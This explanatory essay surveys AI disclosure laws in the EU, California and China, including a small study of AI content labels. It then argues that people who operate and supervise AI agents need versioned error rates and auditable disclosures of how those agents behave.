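By December 2026, disclosure laws mainly protected people who might mistake a machine for a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances.

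California has separate laws for different kinds of chatbot. The oldest, from 2018, appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under that section, even if the bot's sales pitch is misleading.

A law on companion chatbots followed on January 1, 2026. It requires disclosure if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* notes that users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the law doesn't cover chatbots used solely for customer service, internal research or operations.

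A third law, California's *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026), fills the gap for customer service. The governor signed it on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. If the chatbot would probably mislead a reasonable customer, the business must disclose what it is in the medium the chatbot uses, so a voice agent has to say it aloud. The business must also let customers ask for a human, and try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day.

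The right to a human agent may improve calibration more than the label does. A customer who knows that the chatbot handles refunds badly can ask for a clerk. But the law doesn't require the company to tell customers about this weakness.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026, *See, trust, and interact*). Shortly before the rules took effect, Chen, Lai and colleagues tested labels on 60 high school students in Henan province. A simple label raised students' trust in the replies of AI accounts on social media but lowered their trust in news posts with AI images. With only 20 students per group, this is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that a label will have the same effect on every kind of content.

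### Operators who need a different kind of disclosure

These laws do little for operators. A medical student who logs in to practice on an AI patient already knows what it is, so the European exception would normally apply. A simulated customer in an engineer's test talks to another program, so there is nobody to inform. California's customer service law covers customers who live in the state and exempts lines intended only for employees or for other businesses. A contact-center supervisor whose job is to oversee an AI agent already knows that it is a machine.

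The AI Act's definition of AI literacy comes closer to what operators need. As quoted in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026), it includes the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI in an informed way. Haritz and colleagues argue that courses on machine learning should make calibrated trust an explicit goal. That is sensible, but a general course can't teach a supervisor how often this month's version of the agent gets refunds wrong.

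The supervisor needs the agent's measured error rate on each task, with the date and version, to avoid mistaking its calm voice for competence. An instructor might mistake a simulated patient's limits for those of the program, and so needs to see the patient's instructions, much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let people read the chatbot's instructions. If the patient's instructions say to be vague about dates, the vagueness is part of the exercise. The instructor also needs to know the program's real faults, such as sometimes misreading questions, because the instructions don't list them.

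Someone has to keep such information accurate and up to date. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company can misstate its chatbot's purpose, and they want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. A company could also understate its agent's error rate, or leave an old figure in place after an update makes the agent worse. A supervisor who relied on that figure would stop checking the calls that had started to go wrong.
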